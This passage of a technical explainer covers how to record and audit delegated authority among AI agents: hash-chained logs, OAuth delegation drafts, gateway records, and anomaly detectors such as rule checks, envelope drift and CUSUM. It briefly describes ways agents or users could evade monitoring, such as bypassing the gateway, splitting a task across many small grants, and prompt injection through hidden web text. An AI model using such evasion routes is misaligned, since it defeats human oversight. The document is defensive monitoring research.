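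### Logs that reveal tampering

Even a complete record is of little use if someone can quietly edit it. A hash-chained log makes editing detectable by including in each entry's hash the hash of the entry before it:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, rₙ)

Here rₙ is the nth entry and H is the hash function. Suppose the log contains, in order, the manager's grant to A, A's grant to C, a $120 payment to Vendor 1 and a $400 payment to Vendor 2. If someone changes C's limit in the second entry, h₂ changes, and so do h₃ and h₄. An auditor who kept a copy of the original h₄ will find that it no longer matches the one computed from the log.

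The outside copy is essential because anyone who controls the whole log can change the second entry and recompute the later hashes almost instantly. They can also delete the $400 payment at the end, which leaves a shorter log with consistent hashes. If the company sends its latest hash to the auditor every hour, the auditor can detect changes to any entry made before the last hash was sent, but the company can still rewrite later entries undetected. For an agent that takes one action a second, that could be up to 3,600 entries. Sending the hash every minute would reduce this to 60.

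The hash chain does not prove that the entries were true when they were written. If C writes its own log, it can record "$120 for paper" and buy something else, or leave out the purchase entirely, and the hashes will still be consistent. A gateway that records calls as they pass through it usually produces a more reliable log than the agent does, although it cannot record calls that bypass it.

The chain also doesn't prove that everyone sees the same log. The company could keep one internally consistent version for the manager and another for the auditor, and they would discover this only by comparing hashes. Public logs of web certificates let outsiders make such comparisons. Bucci suggests SCITT, an IETF effort on auditable logs of signed statements, as a similar layer for delegation.

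If C signs each entry, the log's keeper cannot invent a payment by C, and C's owner will find it harder to deny a real one. But anyone who steals C's key can still produce valid signatures. Bucci and Lu point out that the value of a record as evidence also depends on how people generate, protect and retain it, which cryptography cannot settle.

### Where the standards stand

Token exchange is a published IETF standard. Box, Microsoft, Red Hat and Salesforce were already using the pattern in production when the standard was published, according to the announcement, *The OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange specification is now RFC 8693*. Their use shows that companies can deploy token exchange at scale, but not that they preserve the full delegation chain. Macaroons are older but have no formal standard. Madden (2024), in slides on macaroons, gives the lack of a standard as a reason not to use them, although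 they can carry OAuth fields, such as the expiry time, as conditions.

Most of the work on delegation chains is in draft. The furthest along is a method for carrying identity and authorisation from one organisation's systems to another's. The IETF's OAuth working group strongly supported it and prepared it for the steering group that approves standards, and the login software Keycloak already implements it. Many of the others are individual drafts, which anyone can submit and which lapse after about six months unless someone renews them.

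Several of these drafts address the weaknesses of the "act" claim. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define six sets of rules for preserving and validating the sequence of actors. Some would show the recipient the whole chain, and others only part of it or just the current actor. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain Delegation for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens*, propose a new claim containing a chain that recipients can verify cryptographically. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, wants a common way to represent actors across token types. Kumar (2026) proposes attenuated delegation through token exchange but doesn't cover budget ledgers or how to store audit records, so the draft would not track C's $1,000.

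*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes how to apply and extend existing standards for agents instead of creating new protocols. Its authors include people from OpenAI, AWS and Okta. The two approaches are compatible, and Parecki of Okta co-wrote both this draft and the one by Liu and colleagues. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Xue, 2026) combines several OAuth extensions, including evidence of the user's consent and delegation over several steps. For now, two companies that want to read each other's delegation chains probably have to agree on a format themselves.

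The OpenID Foundation, which maintains OpenID Connect, has specifications for related problems. AuthZEN 1.0 standardises how a checkpoint requests a policy decision, while the Shared Signals Framework and its companion CAEP let services notify each other of changes, such as the end of a session. Bucci expects these notifications to include information about delegated authority one day, but nobody has standardised that information. The US standards agency NIST was at an earlier stage when Bucci reviewed its work. In a concept paper, its cybersecurity centre asked how to identify and authorise agents, audit their actions and limit prompt injection (hidden instructions in the material an agent reads). OpenTelemetry, an open-source standard, gives developers a common format for traces, but a link between two operations does not by itself identify the grant that authorised them.

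Purpose is the most obvious omission from these standards. If the office finds six boxes of paper in a cupboard and no longer needs the order, a payment by C would still pass every check. Bucci calls this "ghost execution". An OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests can state a purpose when the server issues a token, but it cannot end the authority once that purpose is fulfilled. Hardt's draft protocol, AAuth, comes closer by attaching a "mission" to the delegation, but according to Bucci it does not yet support attenuated delegation.

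No standard expresses whether the principal can still intervene, either. If the manager falls seriously ill on Tuesday, the tokens do not change. Bucci wants systems to track this as "subject agency state", with five levels from normal to permanently incapacitated, and to infer the level from signs such as presence, responsiveness and patterns of behaviour. This is risky because software could mistake a holiday for an incapacity, and few employees would welcome a system that watches them for signs of impairment. Bucci also does not settle who would have the authority to decide a person's level. An employer could solve much of the problem more simply by recording, with each grant, a deputy who can revoke it and the date when someone last confirmed that the work was still wanted.

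## Can ordinary logs show under whose authority an action was taken?

Companies already log much of what their software does. If an overseer could infer from those logs which grant each action was taken under, nobody would have to add delegation records to every tool. In June 2026, Mishra and Sharad argued that this inference is impossible in general, because different assignments of authority can produce exactly the same log.

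The argument covers two kinds of record, audit logs and traces. An audit log lists events, usually with the account that acted, the action, the resource, the outcome and the time. A trace adds the causal links between operations. Each operation after the first refers to the one that started it, and all of them carry the same trace identifier. *Backstitch* (2026) compares a trace to a parcel's tracking number, which lets a delivery company reconstruct the parcel's journey through many depots.

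### One log, two explanations

Mishra and Sharad's counterexample has six events in two traces, and two delegations that use the same tools. For an office version, suppose the travel desk has also authorised B to search the three vendors' catalogues. B runs twice on Wednesday, at 10:00 and 10:05, and searches all three catalogues each time. The first three columns of the table show what the log contains, and the last two show two possible accounts of whose authority B was using.

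| Event | Trace | Action | First explanation | Second explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:00 run | B searches Vendor 1 | Manager | Manager |
| 2 | 10:00 run | B searches Vendor 2 | Manager | Manager |
| 3 | 10:00 run | B searches Vendor 3 | Manager | Travel desk |
| 4 | 10:05 run | B searches Vendor 1 | Travel desk | Manager |
| 5 | 10:05 run | B searches Vendor 2 | Travel desk | Manager |
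| 6 | 10:05 run | B searches Vendor 3 | Travel desk | Travel desk |

In the first explanation, B worked for the manager at 10:00 and for the travel desk at 10:05. In the second, B compared Vendors 1 and 2 for the manager and checked Vendor 3 for the travel desk at 10:00, then repeated all three searches at 10:05 in case prices had changed. Both explanations have the same events, times and causal links.

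The difference matters if the travel desk revoked B's authority at 10:03. In that case, B made three unauthorised searches under the first explanation but only one under the second. Other explanations are possible too, because there are 62 ways to divide six events between two delegations, even if each delegation must have at least one.

Mishra and Sharad's general proposition is that the events in a log, their attributes and their causal links are not enough to determine which events ran under which delegation. The proof takes any log with at least two events, supposes that there were two delegations, and divides the events between them in two different ways. It assumes that nothing in the log depends on the division, so both divisions produce the same log and a reader cannot choose between them. The division is therefore "non-identifiable". More data of the same kind would not help, because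 a thousand more searches by B would only add a thousand events to assign.

The proof is valid, but its conclusion depends almost entirely on its assumption. Real logs often contain hints about whose authority an action was taken under. If the travel desk had authorised B to search Vendor 3 only, an investigator might reject the first explanation, in which B searched Vendors 1 and 2 for the desk. However, this inference assumes that B kept to its limits, which may be what the investigator wants to find out. An investigator who uses a grant's scope to decide which actions were taken under it cannot then use the result to check whether those actions were within scope.

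### Shared authority is not shared causation

Better tracing would not show under whose authority an action was taken, because even a complete trace would show only which operation caused which. When causal links are missing, engineers can often fill them in. *Model Discovery for Virtual Chaos Engineering with Incomplete Tracing* (2026) describes tools that reconstruct a request's path from its timing, its content or the known pattern of calls between programs.

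The causal traces in a log may not match delegations one to one. One delegation covers two traces when C retries after a crash, and one trace covers two delegations when a single run of B serves both the manager and the travel desk. In another of Mishra and Sharad's examples, an agent reads two documents, searches a Slack channel, posts a draft there and writes a report, all within a short time. Grouping these five events by time gives one task, grouping them by tool gives two, and grouping them by trace gives five. All three groupings are plausible, and the log contains no basis for choosing between them.

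*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* also separates the graph of who passed authority to whom from a graph of where information came from and where it can go. An overseer may need both. If a vendor's catalogue page contains hidden instructions and B follows them, the information graph leads back to the page and the authority graph to the manager. Mishra and Sharad would attribute B's action to the manager's grant, even though she never intended it, because B used that grant to act.

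Many systems give each session, meaning one conversation or one run, a number. That number doesn't reliably show which grant an action was taken under, because one grant may need several sessions (sub-agents and retries often start their own) and one session may serve several grants. Session numbers also don't record which grant derives from which, so a manager who searched for A's session would not find C's payments. A company could solve both problems by starting a new session for every grant and recording each session's parent, but it would then be using session numbers as delegation numbers.

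Process mining, the study of business processes through their event logs, has an older version of this problem. Analysts want to group events by case, such as one customer's order, but the logs often lack a case number. *Uncertain Case Identifiers in Process Mining* (2022) describes this grouping as a long-standing challenge. The technique in *Event-Case Correlation for Process Mining using Probabilistic Optimization* (2022) infers the groups, but needs a model of the business process and rules about the data. Someone could write such a model for a fixed procedure like approving invoices, but this is harder for agents, which may take different steps each time they receive the same instruction.

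*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments that recovered some information about responsibility even when conventional logs were missing. This is compatible with Mishra and Sharad's proposition, which rules out a guaranteed unique answer but not a good guess. Such a guess may be enough to decide where to investigate, but it is a weak basis for blaming someone.

### What real logs already record

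The proposition applies only to logs whose contents don't depend on the delegation, and some ordinary logs do record information about it. Google Cloud's *Example logs for service accounts* covers accounts that belong to software instead of a person. If someone creates short-lived credentials for such an account and acts through it, the log entry generally identifies both the account and the person. When several identities act through one another, the log lists them in the original order of delegation, according to Google Cloud's *Package google.cloud.audit*.

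However, these entries identify people and accounts, not particular grants. If the manager authorises A to buy paper on Monday and chairs on Tuesday, the entries for both purchases show the same names. The creation of the short-lived credentials is closer to a record of the grant, but Google Cloud logs it only if the customer turns on an additional log. Some of Google's service agents also record a job number and the person who created the job. For service agents in general, Google Cloud says it "can be hard to tell" on whose behalf they acted.

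A company could close much of the gap with existing tools by creating a separate account or credential for every grant. The account name in each log entry would then identify the grant, and the assumption behind the proof would no longer hold. This would be easy for the three grants in the office, but a company that makes hundreds of thousands of grants a day would need software to issue the credentials and record which grant each one represents, which amounts to building a delegation record.

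The common formats for tracing agents do not yet provide such a record. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, which are still in development, have fields that identify the agent and the conversation, but the fields listed for creating an agent do not include a delegation. Kube Agentic Networking's *Observability in Agentic Networking* is a proposal for Kubernetes, software that runs programs across many machines. Under the proposal, each request would include the identifier of the user who delegated authority. This could distinguish the manager's searches from the travel desk's, but not searches made under two different grants from the same manager.

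Agent logs can lack even basic information. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test in which researchers ran existing agent logs through a program that checks rules about sequences of events. The logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps. Checking a rule such as "pay only within an hour of approval" requires both, so the program could do little more than flag risky types of action. *Authorization Architectures*, a review of 89 primary sources, finds few documented deployments that can reliably trace every consequential action to a person, keep it within what that person delegated and let them contest it afterwards.

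### Recording the delegation when the agent acts

Mishra and Sharad propose attaching the delegation to each event as it happens. Their term for the goal is delegation-observability, the ability to reconstruct from the records what happened under a given delegation. This places four requirements on the system:

1. Each event carries the identifier of a lasting delegation from a known principal, and nobody reuses that identifier for a different grant.
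2. The delegation identifier is separate from the trace identifier, so one grant can cover several traces and one trace can contain several grants.
3. When an agent delegates further, the new delegation refers to its parent, so a search for the manager's grant also finds C's payments.
4. Different tools use a common vocabulary for actions. For example, "download" in one tool and "get" in another both count as reading.

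For the records to serve as evidence, the identifier must also come from an authenticated source, not from text the agent supplies. Otherwise an agent could use another's grant, as D did with C's.

The *common information model* (CIM) is Mishra and Sharad's format for these records. A gateway between the agents and their tools intercepts each call, attaches the delegation, translates the action into the common vocabulary and writes the record. It doesn't need to read the agent's prompts or the contents of files. The record for a payment by C might look like this:

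```
time                  2026-10-07T14:02:11Z
event_id              event-2071
delegation_id         grant-to-C
delegation_parent_id  grant-to-A
principal.user_id     office-manager
agent.agent_id        agent-C
tool.name             payment-service
action.semantic       invoke
```

All of these fields are compulsory except the parent identifier, even though the third requirement depends on it. A company that kept only the compulsory fields could not reconstruct a lineage. The format also has no dedicated field for the amount paid or the limits of the grant. An overseer can see that C used its grant to make a payment, but has to consult other records to find out whether C paid $120 or $1,200 and which amount it was allowed to pay.

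If a call reaches the gateway without a delegation, the gateway still records the event and marks its delegation as "unknown". This is better than inferring the delegation from the time or the agent's name, because a later reader could mistake the guess for a verified fact. The overseer can also count the unknown entries to see roughly how much delegation data is missing. If 30 of 100 payments have an unknown delegation, the number recorded under the manager's grant is only a minimum, because some of those 30 may also have been made under it.

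The gateway prioritizes what it can verify, such as the authenticated principal and the tool. It treats the agent's labels as hints and can record a warning when they conflict with the verified information. But B has genuine grants from both the manager's lineage and the travel desk. If B presents the manager's grant while working for the travel desk, the gateway may accept it and produce a record that is wrong but looks reliable. Running a separate copy of B for each grant, with access only to that grant, would reduce the risk.

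### The experiment

To find out how badly reconstruction fails without delegation identifiers, Mishra and Sharad simulated 10,000 users and 100,000 agents with access to a million files. Each delegation produced 20 to 500 events, and 10% to 40% of users had at least two delegations running at once. Only 60% to 80% of events carried a trace identifier, to reflect incomplete tracing in real systems.

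They ran three workflows 3,000 times each. In the first, an agent reads from several tools in parallel and combines the results. The second has agents delegating to other agents, and the third has an agent that retries failed steps and changes course. Mishra and Sharad then tried to recover the delegations with three methods:

- **Traces:** group events by trace identifier, or by session if there is none.
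- **Time windows:** group events that occur close together, using whichever window of 5 seconds, 30 seconds or 2 minutes works best.
- **Combined:** merge the trace and session groups using time, user, agent and tool, which roughly matches how security teams search their logs today.

In the table below, ambiguity is the number of possible groupings that remain, so 1 means only one grouping is left. Recall is the share of a delegation's events that the method finds. All figures are medians.

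| Workflow | Ambiguity: traces | Ambiguity: time windows | Ambiguity: combined | Recall: traces | Recall: time windows | Recall: combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel reads | 1 | 169 | 1,543 | 0.06 | 1 | 1 |
| Several agents | 1 | 10,856 | 107,718 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Retries | 1 | 130 | 1,107 | 0.04 | 1 | 1 |

CIM scores 1 on both measures for every event that passes through the gateway. Mishra and Sharad acknowledge that the design guarantees this score, since the gateway stores the delegation and CIM reads it back. The experiment therefore tests only the three alternatives.

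A method can have low ambiguity and still be wrong. Grouping by trace always gives a single answer in the median case, but for parallel reads that answer contains only 6% of the delegation's events. High recall can also mislead, because recall doesn't fall when a method includes events from other delegations. If an investigator assigned all six of B's searches to the manager, recall for her grant would be 100% under either explanation. The experiment doesn't measure wrongly included events, so the combined method's perfect recall is weak evidence of how useful its groupings are.

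In the simulated workflow with several agents, each delegation produced one connected trace, so authority and causation did not diverge at all. This is the most surprising result, because such a workflow should be difficult for traces, but Mishra and Sharad call it a coincidence of their set-up. In the other two workflows, a delegation typically spread over 35 disconnected pieces for parallel reads and 55 for retries. The experiment therefore shows divergence in those two cases but not when agents delegate to other agents, which is the most relevant case for a delegation chain. The amount of divergence also depends on how engineers set up their tracing. For example, Kube Agentic Networking recommends a common trace identifier for retries, which would presumably join many of the 55 pieces.

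The paper's discussion also does not match its results table. The discussion attributes the ambiguity of 10,856 to traces, and a recall of 0.79 in the worst 5% of parallel reads to the combined method, but the table lists both figures under time windows. Swapped columns would not explain this, because other figures in the discussion match the table. The comparison between the three methods is therefore unreliable until Mishra and Sharad correct it, though the impossibility proof does not depend on the comparison.

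Mishra and Sharad work for a company that sells monitoring software, and they chose the simulation's settings to bring out particular failures. The results show that reconstruction can fail badly, but not how often it fails in real companies.

In a smaller test with real tool calls, CIM added 247 bytes to each 341-byte event and delayed 95% of calls by less than 0.3 milliseconds. For B, at one search a second, that adds less than a megabyte an hour. At the top of the simulated range, with two million delegations a day and 500 events in each, it would add 247 gigabytes a day. Mishra and Sharad expect the overhead to rise in production, as their test produced only about 70,000 events. Nian and colleagues measured a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds for a system that also checks each action beforehand and makes the records tamper-evident. Even that is under 1% of the time between two of B's searches,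 so speed is unlikely to be a good reason for leaving the delegation out of the logs.

The main practical benefit may be simpler investigations. Mishra and Sharad count 6 to 14 steps of matching and combining records to answer a typical question with ordinary logs, compared with 1 to 3 with CIM. With CIM, an investigator can list every resource used under the manager's grant by filtering for that grant and its descendants. With ordinary logs, she has to translate each tool's records, match up the accounts and guess which events belong together. CIM records can also reveal drift, when agents start to use new kinds of actions or resources without a wider grant.

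### What bypasses the gateway

These benefits depend on coverage, the share of actions that the system records. In the simulation, each call had an 80% chance of passing through the gateway, where it would be recorded. If calls are independent, a delegation with 20 events has about a 1% chance of leaving a complete record. With the 95% coverage of the smaller test, the chance rises to about 36%. In practice, gaps probably cluster, because a company tends to connect all of a tool's calls to the gateway or none of them. The manager might therefore have a complete record of B's searches but no record of C's payments.

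Where the company places the gateway affects how easily an agent can avoid it:

- **A proxy on the network** can record everything the agent sends out if network rules block every other route.
- **A library inside the agent's software** is easier to install but records only the calls that use it.
- **Logging inside the service itself** gives the most detail, but only for services the company controls. The office could add it to its own stock database but not to Vendor 1's website.

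Mishra and Sharad argue that missing records can reveal a bypass. If the company lists the tools its agents are supposed to use and one of them produces no records, someone can investigate. But a tool might have no records because nobody needed it that day. If C makes eight payments through the gateway and a ninth around it, the payment tool will still have records, and nobody will notice that a tool missing from the list has none. A lack of records is strong evidence only if the company forces all calls through the gateway and knows that no other route exists.

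Someone could also deliberately evade detection within the gateway's coverage by spreading a suspicious task over many small grants. For example, they could read ten sensitive documents under ten delegations and send them out under an eleventh. No single delegation would look unusual, so the company would have to look across delegations to notice. CIM records the principal behind each grant, so an investigator could find all eleven by searching for that person, and the burst of short-lived grants might also attract attention.

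Evidence collected independently of the gateway can reveal some of what the gateway missed. *ExecWeave* (2026) combines application traces with observations from the operating system. If a tool produces no trace, the operating system may still record that a program deleted a file, but its record may not show which request led to the deletion. For payments, the office already has an independent record, its bank statement. If the statement shows nine payments to Vendor 1 and the gateway recorded eight, the manager knows that one bypassed the gateway, but not which agent made it or under which grant.

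## Which patterns count as anomalies, and how are they found?

Comparing the bank statement with the gateway's records is a simple form of anomaly detection, because the two should agree and any mismatch needs an explanation. Most anomalies are harder to define. *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) defines an anomaly in an agent system as any event that disrupts a task or prevents its effective completion. This definition suits engineers who want the agents to finish their work, but is less useful to an overseer of authority, because C's $400 payment to Vendor 2 might complete the task perfectly. The paper does list unauthorised actions as a type of anomaly, although such actions need not disrupt anything.

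An overseer can compare an agent's actions with the recorded grants, with its earlier actions under the same grant, or with the usual numbers and connections across the whole system. Each comparison needs different records and produces different false alarms.

### Rule checks on the chain

A rule check compares records with one another, so it needs no history of normal behaviour. The monitor keeps a register of each grant's scope, budget, period and parent. When C makes a payment, the monitor follows C's grant up through its parents to the manager. It runs the same checks when an agent makes a grant or someone revokes one.

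| Alarm | What the monitor looks for | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Scope too wide | An action, resource or end date outside the parent grant | The agent also holds authority from another chain |
| Expired grant | An action later than the end date of any grant in the chain | Two computers' clocks differ by a few seconds |
| Orphaned grant | A parent grant that is missing or no longer valid | The parent's record arrived late |
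| Forbidden re-delegation | A new grant under one that allows no further delegation | The agent restarted and the software issued its old grant again |
| Excessive depth | More links back to the principal than the company allows | The task really has many stages |
| Loop | The same agent twice in one chain | An agent passed a question back to the agent that asked it |

Excessive depth can be a sign of malfunction as well as misuse. Wang and colleagues describe agents that keep delegating a task until the chain reaches a depth limit or runs out of time. But a depth limit does not restrict how many sub-agents each agent creates. In Mishra and Sharad's simulation, agents created an average of two to five sub-agents each, over one to four levels. With five sub-agents each and four levels, one grant leads to 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 780 others, none of them more than four levels down.

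The monitor can also check that identifiers are consistent. If the same delegation identifier appears with two different principals, Mishra and Sharad would flag it as a possible attempt to act under someone else's grant. Faulty software that reuses identifiers would trigger the same flag.

Most false alarms from rule checks come from poor records, because the rules leave little room for interpretation. *AZOWL AgentOps* (2026) describes a central checkpoint that compares a request with the agent's registered role, tool permission, task and current lease. Its experiments used synthetic organisations, whose records are presumably better kept than those of a company where people change jobs and forget to close old grants.

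### Checking the total

If A gives five agents $2,000 each from its full $5,000, every grant passes a check against its parent, but together the agents hold $10,000. To catch this, the monitor tests each grant against a running total:

money the agent has spent itself + budgets of the grants it has made ≤ its own budget

A's total is $2,000 after the first grant and $4,000 after the second. The third would bring it to $6,000, so it triggers the alarm. The total includes only grants A made directly. If one of the five agents passes its $2,000 on to another agent, that money counts against the sender's budget and not again against A's.

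If A makes all five grants at the same moment through different servers, each server may read a total of zero and approve its grant. One shared ledger that handles grants in sequence prevents this. Without one, a monitor can add up the grants afterwards, but the agents may already be spending.

The check on totals can also flag a sensible plan. A might ask five agents to negotiate with different suppliers, authorize each to spend $2,000, and expect only two of them to buy anything. In that case, the monitor should add up actual payments instead. If all five agents then spend $1,100 each, they are all well within their own limits, but the lineage has spent $5,500. The manager has to decide which total to limit, since a limit on grants gives an earlier warning and a limit on payments gives fewer false alarms.

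The same approach works for data. Mishra and Sharad suggest an alarm when one lineage touches highly sensitive material in several classes of resource, such as personnel, finance and customer records. They leave each company to decide how many classes should trigger it. A quarterly board report might legitimately use all of them, so a low limit would flag it every time.

Rules can also cover the order of events. Mishra and Sharad's examples include an agent reading a sensitive file and then sharing something outside the company, and a burst of refused requests followed by one that succeeds. The refusals could mean that an agent is trying one account after another until it gets in, or just that its password expired and somebody renewed it.

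### Envelope drift

Rule checks only find departures from limits that someone wrote down. An alternative is to watch for new kinds of behaviour. The envelope of a grant is the set of kinds of action and resource seen so far under it, and Mishra and Sharad describe each kind with four items:

(tool class, action, resource class, sensitivity)

For example, B's catalogue searches might all count as (vendor website, read, catalogue, public), so a thousand searches would add only one entry to the envelope. The envelope of the manager's grant to A also includes C's payments, because it covers the whole lineage.

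A detector could look for drift (growth of the envelope without a recorded grant of wider authority) as follows:

1. Collect the entries from the first actions under a grant and use them as the baseline.
2. When a later action produces an entry outside the baseline, check whether it is on the company's list of high-impact entries.
3. If it is, search the lineage for a recorded grant or approval that covers it.
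4. If there is none, raise an alarm.

In Mishra and Sharad's example, a user asks an agent to summarise the company's fourth-quarter sales. The table shows the agent's four actions and one possible way to classify them.

| Action | Envelope entry | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the sales spreadsheet | (documents, read, sales data, internal) | Baseline |
| Searches the customer database | (customer database, read, customer data, confidential) | Baseline |
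| Reads a table of employees' pay | (personnel database, read, pay data, restricted) | New, with higher sensitivity |
| Posts a detailed breakdown in a widely read Slack channel | (messaging, share, message, internal) | New, and the first time the agent shares anything |

Nobody gave the agent wider authority after it searched the customer database, so reading the pay table is drift. An alarm here would come before the agent shares the result, though perhaps only seconds before.

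The alarm depends on which entries the company lists as high-impact. Mishra and Sharad give external sharing and writing to a sensitive resource as examples. A company that listed just these two would probably get no alarm here, because the agent only read the pay table and posted to what was presumably an internal channel. The company would have to add "read restricted data" and "share for the first time" to its list.

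A longer list creates false alarms. In another version of the task, Mishra and Sharad have the agent write a memo about the sales figures and share it in a restricted finance channel, as the user wanted. But after a baseline of two read actions, sharing the memo is as new as the Slack post in the table. The two posts differ in their audience, which is not one of the four items. The record format has an optional field for recipient type, and adding it to the envelope would help distinguish the two.

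The length of the baseline is also hard to choose. Reading the pay table counts as normal if the baseline includes the agent's first three actions, but if it includes only the first, even searching the customer database counts as new. A company that runs the same task every quarter could instead build the baseline from earlier summaries, as long as none of them went wrong in the same way.

Mishra and Sharad's outline of the detector also has a timing problem, because it checks for an approval recorded *after* the envelope changes. Taken literally, this rule would raise an alarm even if approval was given a minute before the agent read the pay table, but would clear the alarm if approval was given an hour later. The detector should check for approval before the action and treat a later approval as the outcome of the review.

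Even a well-tuned envelope ignores amounts, so reading one customer's record produces the same entry as reading 100,000. C's payments to Vendor 1 and Vendor 2 also look the same, although a rule check would catch the one to Vendor 2. Conversely, some new entries reflect only a different way of doing the same job. Mishra and Sharad present drift as a reason for review and don't claim that it reveals the cause. They did not measure how often the detector is right.

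### Changes in volume

Detecting a change in volume requires counting grants. If A normally makes about four grants an hour, a simple rule could raise an alarm when A makes more than eight in any hour. This would catch a sudden fan-out, in which one agent delegates to many others at once, but would miss a smaller, sustained increase.

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a standard method for finding lasting changes. It keeps a score W and updates it after each count x:

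Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + xₜ − m − k)

Here m is the normal average and k is the slack, the amount of extra activity the method allows. Counts above m + k raise the score and counts below it lower the score, but never below zero. The method raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold h. In the table, m is 4, k is 1 and h is 6.

| Hour | Grants by A | Grants minus 5 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −1 | 0 |
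| 2 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | −2 | 0 |
| 4 | 6 | +1 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | −1 | 0 |
| 6 | 7 | +2 | 2 |
| 7 | 6 | +1 | 3 |
| 8 | 7 | +2 | 5 |
| 9 | 7 | +2 | 7 (alarm) |

A never makes more than seven grants in an hour, so the simple rule never triggers. CUSUM raises an alarm in hour 9 because the small excesses add up. The score was last at zero in hour 5, which suggests that the change began in hour 6. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026), which uses CUSUM to detect attacks on language models, calls this a standard way to date a change.

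Without the reset to zero, a long quiet period would build up a large negative score, which a real increase would first have to cancel out. The slack keeps the score from creeping up while nothing is wrong. *Sequential Change Point Detection for PSK Modulation Switching* (2026), a signal-processing paper, sets the tolerated level halfway between the averages expected before and after the change. To detect a rise from four grants an hour to six, the company would therefore set the level at five, as in the table.

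Larger changes set off the alarm sooner. If A's average rises to six, the score gains about one point an hour and the alarm takes about six hours. If the average jumps to ten, the alarm comes in the second hour. A rise to five adds nothing to the score on average, so only chance fluctuations would set off the alarm. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but longer delays. In *Assured Autonomy*, Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2025) would also consider missed detections and the workload of the people reviewing the alarms.

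CUSUM's main weakness in monitoring an AI agent is that it needs a reliable normal average. An end-of-year rush, a new project or a better model could each change A's habits for good reasons. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) points to work on systems of agents in which a fixed baseline may be inadequate because the agents learn or their inputs adapt. Classic versions of CUSUM also require knowing what the data look like before a change, or at least assuming a simple pattern. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) describes this as impractical for free-form inputs and outputs of generative AI. This requirement is much less of a problem for counts of grants or payments, which is a good reason to apply CUSUM to the delegation record rather than the agents' text.

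A detector developed on one system can work poorly on another. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) developed detection rules on one language model and applied them unchanged to two others. A CUSUM rule caught 6 of 18 drifting conversations with one model and 1 of 18 with the other. A simple threshold rule on a different measure caught 11 and 16 of the 18, respectively, but also raised alarms in 6 and 3 of 12 stable conversations. In another part of the study, the decline began with the first turn, before the detector could observe any normal behaviour. These tests did not involve delegated authority, but they are a reason to avoid buying a detector with preset thresholds.

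Examples of normal behaviour are usually easier to get than examples of misuse, so the monitors in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) learn only from healthy runs and use CUSUM to add up how surprising later behaviour is. The statistical monitor takes little compute because it doesn't use a language model. A language model then examines the cases that need a closer look.

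### New links between agents

The connections between agents can change even when the volume of activity does not. A simple detector keeps a list of which agents normally deal with each other and flags any new pair. If the travel desk's agent sends C an instruction for the first time, the detector would flag it even if C made no more payments than usual.

This works well for a small, stable group of agents. However, Wang and colleagues note that many recent systems create sub-agents as needed for each task. Their links are all new, so the detector would constantly raise alarms. It could compare roles instead, and treat "a purchasing agent instructs a payment agent" as normal whichever agents are involved, but then it might miss an instruction from the wrong purchasing agent.

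*SentinelAgent* (2025) uses a more elaborate version of this approach. It represents the agents' interactions as a graph that changes as they work, and looks for anomalies in nodes, edges and paths. In the purchasing example, a node anomaly might be a payment attempt by B, which should only search. An edge anomaly might be the travel desk's instruction to C. If hidden text on a vendor's web page caused a payment by C, a path anomaly might run from the page through B and A to that payment, even though each step could look ordinary by itself.

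SentinelAgent then uses a language model to interpret events in the graph, based on security policies and context, and to intervene if necessary. A language model can detect that a message makes no sense for the task, which simple counting cannot do. But *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* points out that using a model as a judge requires a model call for every check and that such judges are not neutral.

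*MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 detection methods, including graph-based ones. Teams of agents worked on escape-room-style puzzles built from mathematics, coding and planning tasks with known answers, so that a program could label every step as right or wrong. The methods then had to find the wrong steps, which made up about 20% of the 17,180 steps in the set.

The methods depended heavily on labelled examples. Labels helped about 1.5 times as much as in earlier tests on ordinary tables of data. This is a problem for oversight, because few companies have many labelled examples of misuse. The detectors were also poor at finding the errors that caused further errors. In the office, a detector could flag C's wrong payment but miss the catalogue entry that B misread an hour earlier.

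Results also varied with the language model inside the agents, possibly because the models led agents to make different kinds of errors. With four of the models, agents got at least 97% of one type of observation step right, but with DeepSeek-R1 they got only 46% right. DeepSeek-R1 made no mistakes in choosing which puzzle to solve next, while GPT-5.4 got about a third of those choices wrong. A company that replaces the model inside its agents will therefore probably need to rebuild its baseline.

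The anomalies that Ma and colleagues studied are mistakes in a task, not misuse of authority, so the results are only indirect evidence of how well a graph-based detector would find an improper grant. They do show that checking the final result is not enough, because 8% to 30% of the failed steps, depending on the model, occurred in puzzles that the agents went on to solve.

### Patterns that appear only in joined records

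Some problems are hard to recognise in any single agent's records. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) describes a customer-support service with 45 agents: 20 for general questions, 15 for technical problems and 10 for billing. In conversations about refunds, customers give negative feedback to a general agent 12% of the time, a technical agent 15% and a billing agent 18%, compared with a normal rate of 5%. Each team sees a fault in its own agent and tries to fix it, for example by retraining the agent to recognise refund requests.

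Joining the records by customer reveals a different cause. Refund requests pass through an average of 2.4 agents before anyone resolves them. Customers are dissatisfied 18% of the time when they deal with two or more agents, compared with 6% when they deal with one. The agents are passing customers around, which retraining them individually won't solve, so the company needs to change the routing. The scenario is hypothetical and comes from a threat-modelling exercise that used generative AI, so the numbers only illustrate the mechanism.

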